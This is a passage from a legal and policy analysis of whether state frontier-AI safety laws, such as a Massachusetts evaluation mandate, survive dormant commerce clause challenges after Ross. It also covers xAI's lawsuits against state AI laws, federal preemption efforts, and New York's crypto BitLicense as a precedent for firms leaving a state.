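*Ross* also mentions a "horizontal separation of powers", meaning the limits that each state's authority places on the others. Dynar (2023), in *Extraterritorial state statutes and the emerging horizontal separation of powers doctrine*, saw this as an argument that future lawsuits could use. Judge Kendall left these arguments open in the Illinois case, so a state that wins on the commerce clause could still lose on one of them.

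### How the justices divided on Pike balancing

The producers' second argument in *Ross* was that Proposition 12 cost outsiders far more than it benefited Californians. To avoid dismissal, they needed a majority to agree that they had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce and that a court could weigh that burden against the law's benefits. Each point had majority support, but only four justices accepted both (separate opinions reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2023).

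| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Had the producers described a substantial burden? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Could a court weigh it against the law's benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |

Gorsuch compared the weighing to deciding whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Voters had acted on a moral belief about cruelty, and he saw no legal rule for comparing that belief with farmers' expenses. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed on this point, although she considered the burden substantial.

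Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought judges could weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, but they did not do so in this case. They joined the part of Gorsuch's opinion holding that the producers had shown only harm to their preferred way of doing business. Farmers could give all their pigs more space, keep pork bound for California separate, or stop selling there.

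Chief Justice John Roberts's dissent considered the effect on the whole market. The producers had alleged $290 million to $348 million in new capital costs, and said that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply, because processors send cuts from one pig to many states. Roberts would have sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the weighing of burdens against benefits could go ahead.

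When no explanation has a majority, lower courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh conclude in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023) that the narrowest reasoning here is the four-justice view that the burden was not substantial. Mezzina thinks following that view puts trial judges in a difficult position because five justices rejected it.

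### Weighing an evaluation against a catastrophe

A rough calculation shows how the test might work for AI. All the figures are assumptions except the population shares, which are approximate. Suppose Massachusetts requires four evaluations a year from each of five large developers, at $5 million each for fees, staff time and computing power. The total cost is:

5 developers × 4 evaluations × $5 million = $100 million a year

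Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI catastrophe that would cost the country $100 billion, including a money value for lives lost, and that evaluations would prevent one such catastrophe in ten. The expected benefit to the whole country is:

0.01 × 0.1 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

The cost and the benefit are equal, but the test refers to local benefits, and Massachusetts has about 2 percent of the US population. If the harm would be spread evenly across the population, the state's share of the benefit is only $2 million a year, and the burden is 50 times as large. California has nearly 12 percent of the population, so its local benefit from the same law would be about $12 million a year.

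A judge who counted only in-state benefits would therefore treat a small state's safety law as worse than an identical law in a large state. That is hard to reconcile with the states' equal standing under the Constitution. Gorsuch raised the reverse problem in *Ross*, objecting that the dissent's approach would give states with small markets more power than states with large ones. Massachusetts would argue that protecting its residents is a local benefit even if the same evaluation protects everyone else.

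Delay could cost developers more than the evaluators' fees. The Senate text does not delay releases, but if another law delayed each of five developers by 30 days on each of two releases a year, at $2 million a day, they would lose another $600 million. The total burden would be $700 million, seven times the cost of the evaluations alone.

The state does not need the benefits to exceed the costs, because a court strikes down a law only when the burden is *clearly* excessive. Before the court weighs the two, the developer has to show that the burden is substantial. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, four evaluations would cost $20 million, or 0.2 percent of that revenue. The pork producers lost even though they alleged larger costs, both in total and relative to the size of their businesses.

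The justices would disagree about this example. Gorsuch and Justice Clarence Thomas would probably refuse to weigh a company's expenses against public safety. Sotomayor and Kagan would probably find the burden too small to need weighing. Barrett is harder to predict, because her objection in *Ross* was that a moral interest cannot be compared with money. An AI safety law is partly meant to prevent property damage, which courts routinely measure in dollars, so she might weigh an AI law even though she would not weigh Proposition 12.

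The probabilities are an even bigger problem. The national benefit falls to $10 million if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, and rises to $1 billion if it is 10 percent. No judge can determine that chance from past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened.

Courts in this position tend to look for warning signs. Mezzina described an Iowa law that banned 65-foot trailers, which were standard in the surrounding states, but allowed 55-foot ones. Truckers had to avoid Iowa or move their loads to smaller trucks at the border. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it greatly disrupted traffic and the justices did not believe it made roads safer.

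A judge who doubted that evaluations worked could likewise cut the assumed one-in-ten success rate to almost zero. Massachusetts's best response would be examples of outside evaluators finding a dangerous ability that the developer had missed, which would be more persuasive than a larger estimate of the damage.

### Which designs are safest

We can judge each of the main designs by where the regulated conduct takes place and how heavy a burden it creates. None discriminates against interstate commerce if the state writes it carefully. Evaluation appears twice in the table because the wording of an evaluation requirement makes so much difference.

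| Design | Extraterritoriality risk | Pike risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure about models offered in the state | Low | Low | Safest |
| Evaluation required for models offered in the state | Low | Low to moderate | Fairly safe |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models in the state | Low | Moderate | Fairly safe |
| Evaluation required of all large developers, wherever they operate | Substantial | Moderate | Uncertain |
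| Ban on training or releasing unsafe models anywhere | High | High | Weakest |

Disclosure is the safest thing for a state to demand because it costs little and one document can satisfy several states. Jay still objected on the a16z panel to laws that make developers file documents before releasing a model. He warned that such a rule would open the way to more intrusive ones, because a company would need one state's permission to act in a national market. That concern is weaker where the filing rule covers only activity in the state, as New York's does.

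Disclosure duties are most open to challenge when they cover conduct elsewhere, as the Massachusetts requirement to report on the internal use of models in other states does. A company could also challenge forced disclosure on First Amendment grounds, as xAI has done in a lawsuit over California's training data law.

A ban on releasing unsafe models within the state is a much stricter rule, but *Ross* supports it well. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an old principle that a state may keep out products it considers harmful to its people, as long as it does not discriminate. A developer would break the law only by releasing the model in that state, so it could comply by staying out. The ban's strictness alone therefore does not make it unconstitutional.

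The Massachusetts evaluation requirement is harder to defend as the Senate wrote it, because it covers developers without customers in the state and models used only inside a company. Even if a court limited it to companies that do business in Massachusetts, its coverage of internal models would still be the hardest part to defend, because nobody in the state could buy or use them.

Legislators could fix much of this by requiring evaluations only from developers that offer models in Massachusetts. They could go further and forbid a developer to offer a model there until an evaluator had examined it. That wording would fit the precedent best, because it closely follows Proposition 12, for which California planned to let private organizations certify that farms complied. It would also give the state more power over a release, though a developer could avoid the law by leaving Massachusetts.

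A ban on training or releasing unsafe models anywhere is the demand most likely to fail. If Massachusetts punished a Texas company for training a model in Texas and selling it only to Texans, it would be regulating another state's commerce directly.

The best defense of such a ban is that a model released in another state can cause harm within this one. A model released in Texas, for example, might help someone spread a disease in Boston. *Ross* cites *Strassheim v. Daily*, a 1911 case that lets a state prosecute someone for acts committed elsewhere if those acts were intended to cause harm within the state and did cause it. But a developer that releases a model does not intend to cause an epidemic, and one may never happen. The argument would also let every state regulate every frontier model, because each could point to the same risk.

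California is in a different position because frontier developers do much of their training and decision-making there. A California ban on training dangerous models in the state would regulate local conduct, even though it would affect users everywhere. California could regulate OpenAI's work in San Francisco but not a Texas company's work in Austin.

### Whether model development belongs to Congress

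Opponents of state frontier laws argue that Congress should set the rules for building AI models. a16z would let states police harmful uses of AI within their borders but leave the national market to federal law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has also called for a national framework.

The developers' best argument is that it is hard to make a separate frontier model for each state. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh doubted in *Ross* that most could afford to. A developer trains one model at enormous cost and offers it to everyone. If Massachusetts requires a change in how the company trains it, people in Ohio, who cannot vote in Massachusetts, get the changed model too.

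The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), when it struck down a state limit on the length of trains. A railroad had to break up its trains at the border or run shorter ones across several states, so the strictest state could set the rule for its neighbors. *Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, suggests that matters involving the internet are a natural fit for this line of cases.

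Arnold & Porter is more cautious. The firm thinks states are fairly secure legally when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. A state that regulates development elsewhere is more open to challenge, and a developer's having a few employees or customers in the state may not be enough to justify the regulation. The firm considers a Pike claim most promising where a company cannot escape the law by leaving the state's market or keeping a separate product for it.

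Supporters of state laws answer that the pork producers also wanted one national rule, and that the U.S. Supreme Court told them to ask Congress for it. They argue that if Congress has not passed such a rule, judges should not impose one. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal group, reads *Ross* as confirming that the doctrine is mainly about economic protectionism and does not let judges reconsider whether a policy is wise.

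States have also inspected goods and quarantined ships since the country's early years, often with large effects on trade. A required evaluation resembles an inspection, although a state doesn't normally inspect something that stays in a laboratory outside its territory.

The train cases give developers only limited support. Arizona's limit on train length interfered with the trains that carry goods between states, and the Court in *Ross* saw no similar obstacle to commerce in Proposition 12. The state AI laws mostly add duties, and a company can meet all of them by publishing more and testing more often. The laws would conflict if one state required developers to publish an evaluation and another prohibited publishing it.

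Under current case law, a state has the stronger argument when it regulates models offered to its residents, but developers have it when the state regulates out-of-state work on models its residents cannot use.

### Why the power to block users helps the state

Internet companies could once also argue that a website could not keep out visitors from a particular state, so one state's rule would govern what people everywhere could publish. A federal court relied on this reasoning in 1997 when it struck down a New York ban on sending certain pornographic material to minors online.

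Goldsmith and Volokh argue that this reasoning is out of date. Websites now routinely estimate their visitors' locations to sell advertising, detect fraud and obey local laws. A company that can treat users in one state differently is much like a manufacturer that ships different products to different states. It may prefer to run a single national service, but *Exxon* and *Ross* do not protect a preferred way of doing business.

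Courts had begun to accept this before *Ross*. In 2014 the federal appeals court for California rejected a dormant commerce clause challenge to a state law requiring captions on CNN's online videos. The court reasoned that CNN could show the captions to Californians without changing its website for everyone else.

A frontier developer can rarely make a separate model for Massachusetts as easily as CNN could add captions. But it can refuse to offer the model there, and four justices in *Ross* counted withdrawal as one of the producers' options. Arnold & Porter therefore think a Pike claim is relatively unlikely to succeed where a company can use geofencing (geoblocking).

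The easier it is for developers to block Massachusetts users, the easier the state's law is to defend in court, but developers can also avoid the law more easily by leaving the state. If legislators try to prevent that by regulating developers with no business in Massachusetts, the law becomes harder to defend.

Goldsmith and Volokh's argument is conditional on the state excusing a company that makes reasonable efforts to keep its service out of the state. The Massachusetts Senate text has no such defense. Adding one would protect a developer from liability for a few users who got around its filter with a VPN, and make the law easier to uphold.

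The argument is weaker for open-source models. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer on the a16z panel, noted that a developer may be unable to keep such a model out of a state. That developer would therefore have a stronger Pike claim than a company that runs its model on its own servers.

If a developer is able to leave Massachusetts, blocking users there would weaken one of its constitutional arguments and strengthen another. It could hardly argue in court that it was unable to separate the state's users from everyone else after it had done so. But if Massachusetts still demanded evaluations, the developer could argue that the state was now regulating business conducted entirely elsewhere.

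## Lawsuits, lobbying and federal preemption as alternatives to leaving

A developer that dislikes a state law can keep selling there while it tries to get rid of the law. It can sue, hope that the federal administration acts against the state, or ask Congress to preempt the law, which means overriding it with federal law. Legal and lobbying costs are usually small compared with the sales a company would lose by leaving a large state, and a company that stays can still leave later.

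### xAI's lawsuits

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has sued three states over AI laws. Its first target was AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data before offering a model to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains personal information, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that California was forcing it to speak, that the law was too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounted to taking its property.

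The free speech claim depends largely on how strictly the court reviews the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive and which would require California to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. California says the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). On that view, they are facts that help customers choose a product, which courts more readily let states require.

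Judge Jesus Bernal applied a test between the two and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. On March 4, 2026, he denied the company a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28.

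The duty has stayed in force in the 11 months since xAI sued, and xAI has published a summary that names its data sources in broad groups. A company can sue instead of complying only if a court suspends the law or the state agrees to delay enforcement.

Colorado agreed to wait to enforce its 2024 AI Act, which xAI challenged in a lawsuit filed on April 9, 2026. The act required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) list xAI's arguments in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*: the act compelled speech and favored certain viewpoints, regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce, used unconstitutionally vague terms, and denied equal protection. xAI also described developing a model as an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado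 sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

The federal government joined the case on April 24 and raised only an equal protection claim. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general, Phil Weiser, without finding the act unconstitutional. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the pause protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI had not yet requested that injunction.

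On May 14 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a much narrower replacement. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, says the state dropped its burdensome governance requirements and focused on notice to consumers. The privacy group EPIC thinks the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

The lawsuit and the federal intervention probably sped up a change that Colorado was already making. A state working group had proposed a similar rollback on March 17, according to the law firm Proskauer, three weeks before xAI sued. Polis and Weiser had both criticized the original act, and legislators had postponed it.

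The case is still open. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. Weiser held a hearing on his proposed rules on October 26, and business groups there complained about the short time to comply. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to request an injunction and, if necessary, rewrite its complaint. Jena Griswold, who won November's election for attorney general, will take over the case and may be less willing to compromise.

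xAI's third suit shows the cost of waiting. Minnesota banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect and almost three months after the governor signed it. The trial court refused an injunction in September, mainly because of the delay, and did not discuss whether the ban violated the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported in October that the company had managed to block the ban, which, if correct, would mean that a higher court had stepped in.

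### Which claims would work against an evaluation mandate

None of these three laws requires anyone to test a model for catastrophic risk. Some of xAI's arguments would still apply to a law that did, such as the Massachusetts Senate's text.

| Claim | State where xAI raised it | Strength against required evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | California, Colorado, Minnesota | Weak against giving evaluators access, stronger against publishing judgments about risk |
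| Vagueness | California, Colorado | Fairly weak |
| Taking of trade secrets | California | Weak if the developer can protect its secrets |
| Commerce clause | Colorado | Depends on whether the duty covers only models offered in the state |
| Equal protection | Colorado | Very weak |

The free speech claim is the most promising, but it is stronger against some duties than others. Letting an evaluator examine a model is conduct, like letting an inspector into a factory. Even if a court accepted that building a model is expressive, the evaluation would not require the developer to make the model give particular answers. A ban on unsafe releases would be more vulnerable, because a company might have to change the model's answers to release it.

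A requirement to publish risk reports is easier to challenge in court than AB 2013, which requires facts such as when a company collected its data. A Massachusetts risk report would require the developer's opinion about how likely its models are to contribute to a disaster. Courts apply their most lenient test only when a state requires factual and uncontroversial information about a company's product. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services report on whether their designs could expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the state was making companies give opinions about speech and act as its censors.

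Massachusetts could answer that its reports would concern weapons and cyberattacks, which are more like ordinary product hazards than controversial speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which presents a free speech group's brief in the AB 2013 case, supports lenient review of laws that make companies share accurate information about their products. But it is harder to call a prediction accurate when it concerns a disaster that has never happened.

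The Senate text would also make a developer link to its evaluators' report, even if the evaluators rejected the developer's conclusions. A company could object that the state was forcing it to spread someone else's criticism. Massachusetts could avoid the problem by publishing the reports on a government website, but if it dropped the link requirement, it would have to list failure to hire an evaluator as a violation.

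xAI's other claims are weaker here. Phrases in the Massachusetts text such as "reasonably necessary" are imprecise, but courts usually tolerate imprecision in business rules that carry only civil penalties. The text's protections for trade secrets would make it hard for a company to show that the state had taken them. The equal protection claim has almost no relevance, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes bias.

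No lawsuit against California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 is widely known, though someone may have filed one that drew little attention. The RAISE Act and SB 315 are not yet in force, and all three laws require much less than the Massachusetts text. A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI would give developers a reason to challenge the reports SB 53 requires. The ruling would bind federal trial courts in California but not in New York, Illinois or Massachusetts.

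### What the president can do without Congress

President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress through an order he issued on December 11, 2025. On January 9, 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force that the order called for. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

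The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, partly to give the task force its targets. Cooper and colleagues found that it still had not done so in late April. According to the trade publication Telecompetitor, the order asked the department to look for laws that make models alter truthful answers and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. The second group could include SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, since all three mostly require disclosure.

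An executive order cannot cancel any of these laws. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties take priority over state law. An executive order directs federal officials, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Until a court agrees, developers still have to obey the state law.

A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only with power that Congress gave it. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The agency proposed a policy statement in July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). PPC Land noted that the underlying statute does not expressly displace state law, so the FTC argues that it does so by implication.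 EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the agency that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. Even if the FTC is right, its argument hardly applies to evaluations, because an evaluator can test a model without requiring it to give false answers.

In June the president signed another order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A voluntary review gives developers little basis for claiming that federal and state law conflict, since they can take part and still follow state law.

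The administration may have more success withholding money. The December order threatens to withhold some federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. About $20 billion from the broadband program was still on hold at the end of June, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The threat of losing funds could pressure legislators into weakening or repealing a law, but the law remains valid if they refuse.

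California has already resisted similar pressure over its net neutrality rules. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported in November that the state had accepted federal broadband money but said it still wanted to enforce the rules. A smaller state might find that harder, especially if it had already promised the money to local projects.

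### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can reliably override many state laws at once. Its first serious attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The House version of the ban would have lasted ten years and offered almost no federal rules in return, and 40 state attorneys general opposed it.

Later proposals would replace state rules with federal ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a 269-page draft in June 2026. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption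 of state laws* (2026).

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. These states would have lost the power to decide what counts as a violation.

About seven weeks later the two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official. *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from Lori Trahan's office, is a poor guide to the opposition, but even some supporters quoted there had reservations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise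 developers might spend months with no binding duties from either government.

A Senate bill could give the federal government the power to block a model's release, which no state has. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill in September. It would also override state AI laws and require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters reporting on the talks. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

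Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

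None of these proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires, so supporters would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

### Federal ceilings and floors

For a state that wants stricter rules, whether a federal bill sets a ceiling or a floor matters more than the bill's details. A ceiling stops states from demanding more than federal law does. Congress imposed one in 2016, when it overrode Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food. A floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as many do by setting a minimum wage above the federal one.

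A federal ceiling would end most of Massachusetts's leverage over frontier developers, even if the rules were strict. The state could not require four evaluations a year if Congress set the number at one. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors AI safety rules, objected to the June draft because it would turn current state laws from a minimum into a maximum.

A federal floor would help Massachusetts. In the earlier example, four evaluations a year cost each developer $20 million. If federal law already required two of them and the state accepted the results, the Massachusetts law would add only $10 million. A developer would have less to gain by leaving, because it would still have to run the federal evaluations.

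Some preemption bills displace only certain kinds of state law. The June draft distinguished between development and deployment, which would have split the duties in the Massachusetts text. Massachusetts could argue that evaluating a released model regulates deployment, but its argument would be much weaker for models that nobody outside the company can use. Limiting the duty to models offered in the state would help here, as it would against a commerce clause challenge.

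### Complying while waiting for Congress

The prospect of federal preemption makes a company less willing to spend heavily on a permanent response to a state law. Suppose a developer could avoid $20 million a year in costs for the Massachusetts evaluations by spending $60 million once, either to move its staff and contracts out of the state or to rebuild its testing so that each evaluation costs almost nothing extra. The spending would take three years to pay for itself.

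If Congress has a 50 percent chance of displacing the law at the end of each year, the law will last two years on average. The company will save an average of $40 million, less than the $60 million it spent. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the law will last ten years on average and the average saving will rise to $200 million. Leaving is worse than these figures suggest, because the company would also lose its sales in the state.

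Companies can easily overestimate the chance of preemption. A developer that put off its preparations in May 2025, when the House passed the ten-year ban, would have seen California enact SB 53 four months later. Preemption may also be temporary, as in the June draft, which would have let states regulate model development again after three years.

Expected preemption also weakens the case for leaving more than the case for complying. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, so a developer that already gave outsiders secure access to its models could use the same arrangements under federal law. A developer that had paid to leave Massachusetts would still have to build them, and then win back its customers. While the state law's future is uncertain, most developers would do better to meet its requirements as cheaply as they can and keep lobbying Congress.

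## Crypto licensing: who left New York, Washington and Hawaii

No state requires official approval before a company releases an AI model, so existing AI laws can't show whether such a rule would drive developers away. Cryptocurrency companies have faced a similar rule since 2015, when New York began requiring a license for businesses that trade or hold digital currencies such as bitcoin for customers. This is the closest US example of a state requiring approval before a digital service can operate. At least 11 companies left New York rather than apply, but most of the best-funded companies stayed.

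### What New York required

The BitLicense covers five activities: transmitting digital currency, holding it for others, buying and selling it as a business with customers, exchanging it, and issuing or controlling it. The New York State Department of Financial Services' rule, *Virtual Currencies*, requires a company to have the license if any of these activities involves New York or a New York resident, which includes any person or business located in the state. Merchants that accept bitcoin and people who only write software don't need a license.

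An exchange in San Francisco with customers in Buffalo therefore needed a license, but it could avoid this requirement by turning those customers away. A developer can't avoid the Massachusetts AI text that way, because the duties it imposes don't depend on having customers in the state.

An applicant had to submit fingerprints of its leaders and of staff with access to customer funds, background reports by outside investigators, financial statements, and written policies on matters such as money laundering and cybersecurity. The department's superintendent then judged the applicant's finances, experience and character. The superintendent had 90 days to decide, counted from when he or she considered the application complete, and could extend that deadline.

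A licensed company also needs written approval before it offers New Yorkers a "materially new product, service, or activity". An AI law with the same clause might require a developer to get approval for each major new model.

Under the rule, companies already serving New Yorkers had until August 8, 2015 to apply and could keep operating while they waited for a decision. New companies needed approval before they could start.

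### What it cost and how long it took

The application fee was $5,000, but companies spent much more on lawyers and paperwork. Roberts (2015) reported in *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York* that the exchange Coinsetter had spent nearly $50,000 and that Bitstamp put its own cost at about $100,000.

These costs matter most to small companies. A $100,000 application would cost an exchange $20 per customer if it had 5,000 customers in New York, but only 10 cents per customer if it had a million there.

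A company that handled dollars had the added expense of a money transmission license. *NYDFS Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* (Cabral, Weed and Castaneda, 2023) explains that a 2022 amendment also made license holders pay for their own supervision. According to Faisal Khan's consultancy guide, *New York BitLicense*, the state decides case by case how much capital each company must hold and publishes no fixed figure. An applicant therefore can't work out the full cost in advance.

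The wait for approval varied widely. Circle, a payments company, received the first BitLicense about six weeks after the August 2015 deadline. An affiliate of Ripple, another payments company, got one about ten months after the deadline. Coinbase, the largest US exchange, waited until January 2017, more than 17 months after it, and Bitstamp until April 2019. That same month, the department rejected the exchange Bittrex, citing weak money-laundering controls and too little capital.

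CoinDesk's *BitLicense Recipients* (2020) counted 25 approved companies by June 2020. Six of them held a limited purpose trust charter, a state banking charter that companies can use instead of a BitLicense. The other 19 held BitLicenses, which the state had granted slowly at first:

| Period | New BitLicenses | Recipients include |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | Circle |
| 2016 | 1 | Ripple's affiliate |
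| 2017 | 2 | Coinbase, bitFlyer |
| 2018 | At least 6 | Square, BitPay, Xapo |
| January 2019 to June 2020 | Up to 9 | Robinhood Crypto, Bitstamp, SoFi |

New York made entry easier in June 2020. Steptoe's *New York Publishes New Guidance and Proposed Changes to BitLicense*, a law firm's summary, called the measures the most significant since the rule began. They included a conditional license for newcomers that worked with an approved company, and PayPal received the first one that October. New York was still approving companies in November 2026, when the trading firm B2C2 received a BitLicense, according to PYMNTS's *B2C2 Secures New York BitLicense to Unlock Crypto Trading for Banks* (2026).

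### Who left New York and who stayed

ShapeShift was the first to leave New York, about a week after the state published the final BitLicense rule. It let people swap one digital currency for another without opening an account (Roberts, 2015, *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations*). The BitLicense requires companies to verify their customers' identities, so ShapeShift would have had to change the feature that made its service distinctive.

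By mid-August, Roberts's list of companies that had left included Bitfinex, BitQuick, BTCGuild, Eobot, Genesis Mining, GoCoin, Kraken, LocalBitcoins, Paxful and Poloniex. Another 22 companies had applied. Coinbase, Circle, itBit and Gemini stayed.

"We don't see the entire NY exchange market being worth the costs," Kraken's chief executive, Jesse Powell, told CoinDesk (2015). He said competition in the US had also influenced the decision to leave. The exit affected only "several thousand" clients. The company complained that New York banks did not support its users and that the state had not guaranteed action against unlicensed rivals, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Kraken Joins Exchanges Refusing to Apply for a BitLicense*.

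Size alone doesn't explain which exchanges left. Bitfinex had the highest volume of dollar trading of any exchange, according to Finance Magnates' *Bitfinex, Kraken Latest to Pull out of NY*, but it was based in Hong Kong and could keep most of its business without New York. Kraken was based in San Francisco but did not offer dollar trading to US residents, so it had less to gain from good relations with American banks.

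The companies that stayed tended to want that relationship. The New York Stock Exchange had invested in Coinbase. Gemini and itBit obtained trust charters, which, unlike a BitLicense, can let a company act as a trustee for clients' assets. Coinsetter's chief executive disliked the rule but thought a license might help customers feel safer. A company that wants to serve banks and hedge funds still has a strong reason to get a license, because so many of those clients are in New York.

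Companies could also sue. In October 2015, a challenger asked a New York court to rule that the department had no authority to regulate digital currency this way. The court dismissed the case in December 2017, more than two years after companies had to choose between applying and leaving.

### The leavers that stayed away

Kraken and Bitfinex said in 2015 that they hoped to return to New York. More than a decade later, none of the 11 is known to have come back with a BitLicense. *5 Best Crypto Exchanges in New York 2026*, a guide from the crypto tax software company Koinly, says New Yorkers cannot legally use Kraken, Binance or Crypto.com.

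Kraken may return in part through a federal charter. In December 2026, its parent company won conditional approval for a national trust company that would hold assets for Kraken Prime clients (Reiner, 2026, *Kraken Prime to Add Federally Chartered Custody via OCC*). States generally can't require a national bank to get their permission to do federally authorized business. The charter might therefore let Kraken hold assets for New York clients without a BitLicense, but it would not by itself open Kraken's ordinary exchange to New Yorkers.

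Kraken still leaves individual states. It stopped serving Maine in June 2024, citing unspecified "state level considerations" (Kraken, *Upcoming changes for our US clients*, 2025). Customers who had not withdrawn their money by April 12, 2025 would have to claim it from the state as abandoned property.

### Washington: an audit and a license

Washington's Senate Bill 5031, which the governor signed on April 17, 2017, placed digital currency exchanges under the state's existing license for money transmitters. Companies that stored digital currency for customers had to provide an outside security audit when they applied, and they had to hold the same kind of currency they owed their customers (law firm Orrick, 2017). They also had to post a bond of between $10,000 and $550,000.

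Bitfinex, Bitstamp, Kraken and Poloniex left Washington, while Coinbase stayed. Kraken said the cost of meeting the state's requirements had become "prohibitive", according to GeekWire's *New bitcoin regulations shake Washington state’s cryptocurrency industry*.

CoinDesk (2017) reported on April 13, before the governor signed the new law, that Bitfinex, Bitstamp and Poloniex had already moved to leave Washington, so its signing can't be the whole explanation. Washington had regulated digital currency businesses since 2014, and it had told Bitfinex that it needed a license, according to LexBlog. The exchanges may have been reacting to the cost of any state license or to the prospect of the new law, and the timing is consistent with both.

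Bitstamp left Washington but pursued a New York license that it did not receive until 2019. The two states' rules differed, but New York also had about 20 million people to Washington's 7 million, and a larger market can justify a more expensive application.

Kraken returned to Washington around mid-2025. Its announcement, *Washington State*, mentions only "regulatory alignment and platform enhancement". The state still required a license, so it is more likely that Kraken itself had changed. By then it offered more than 450 digital assets, and a larger business could spread the cost of a license over more sales.

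### Hawaii: a reserve that grew with every customer

Hawaii's rule was much harder for a large company to meet. In September 2016 the state told Coinbase to hold cash, or similarly safe assets, equal to the full value of the digital currency it held for customers, and the customers' own bitcoin did not count toward that amount. Coinbase objected that nearly every other state treated the matter differently, as quoted in *Hawaii’s issue with Bitcoin businesses has an obvious and easy solution* by Coin Center, a group that advocates for digital currencies.

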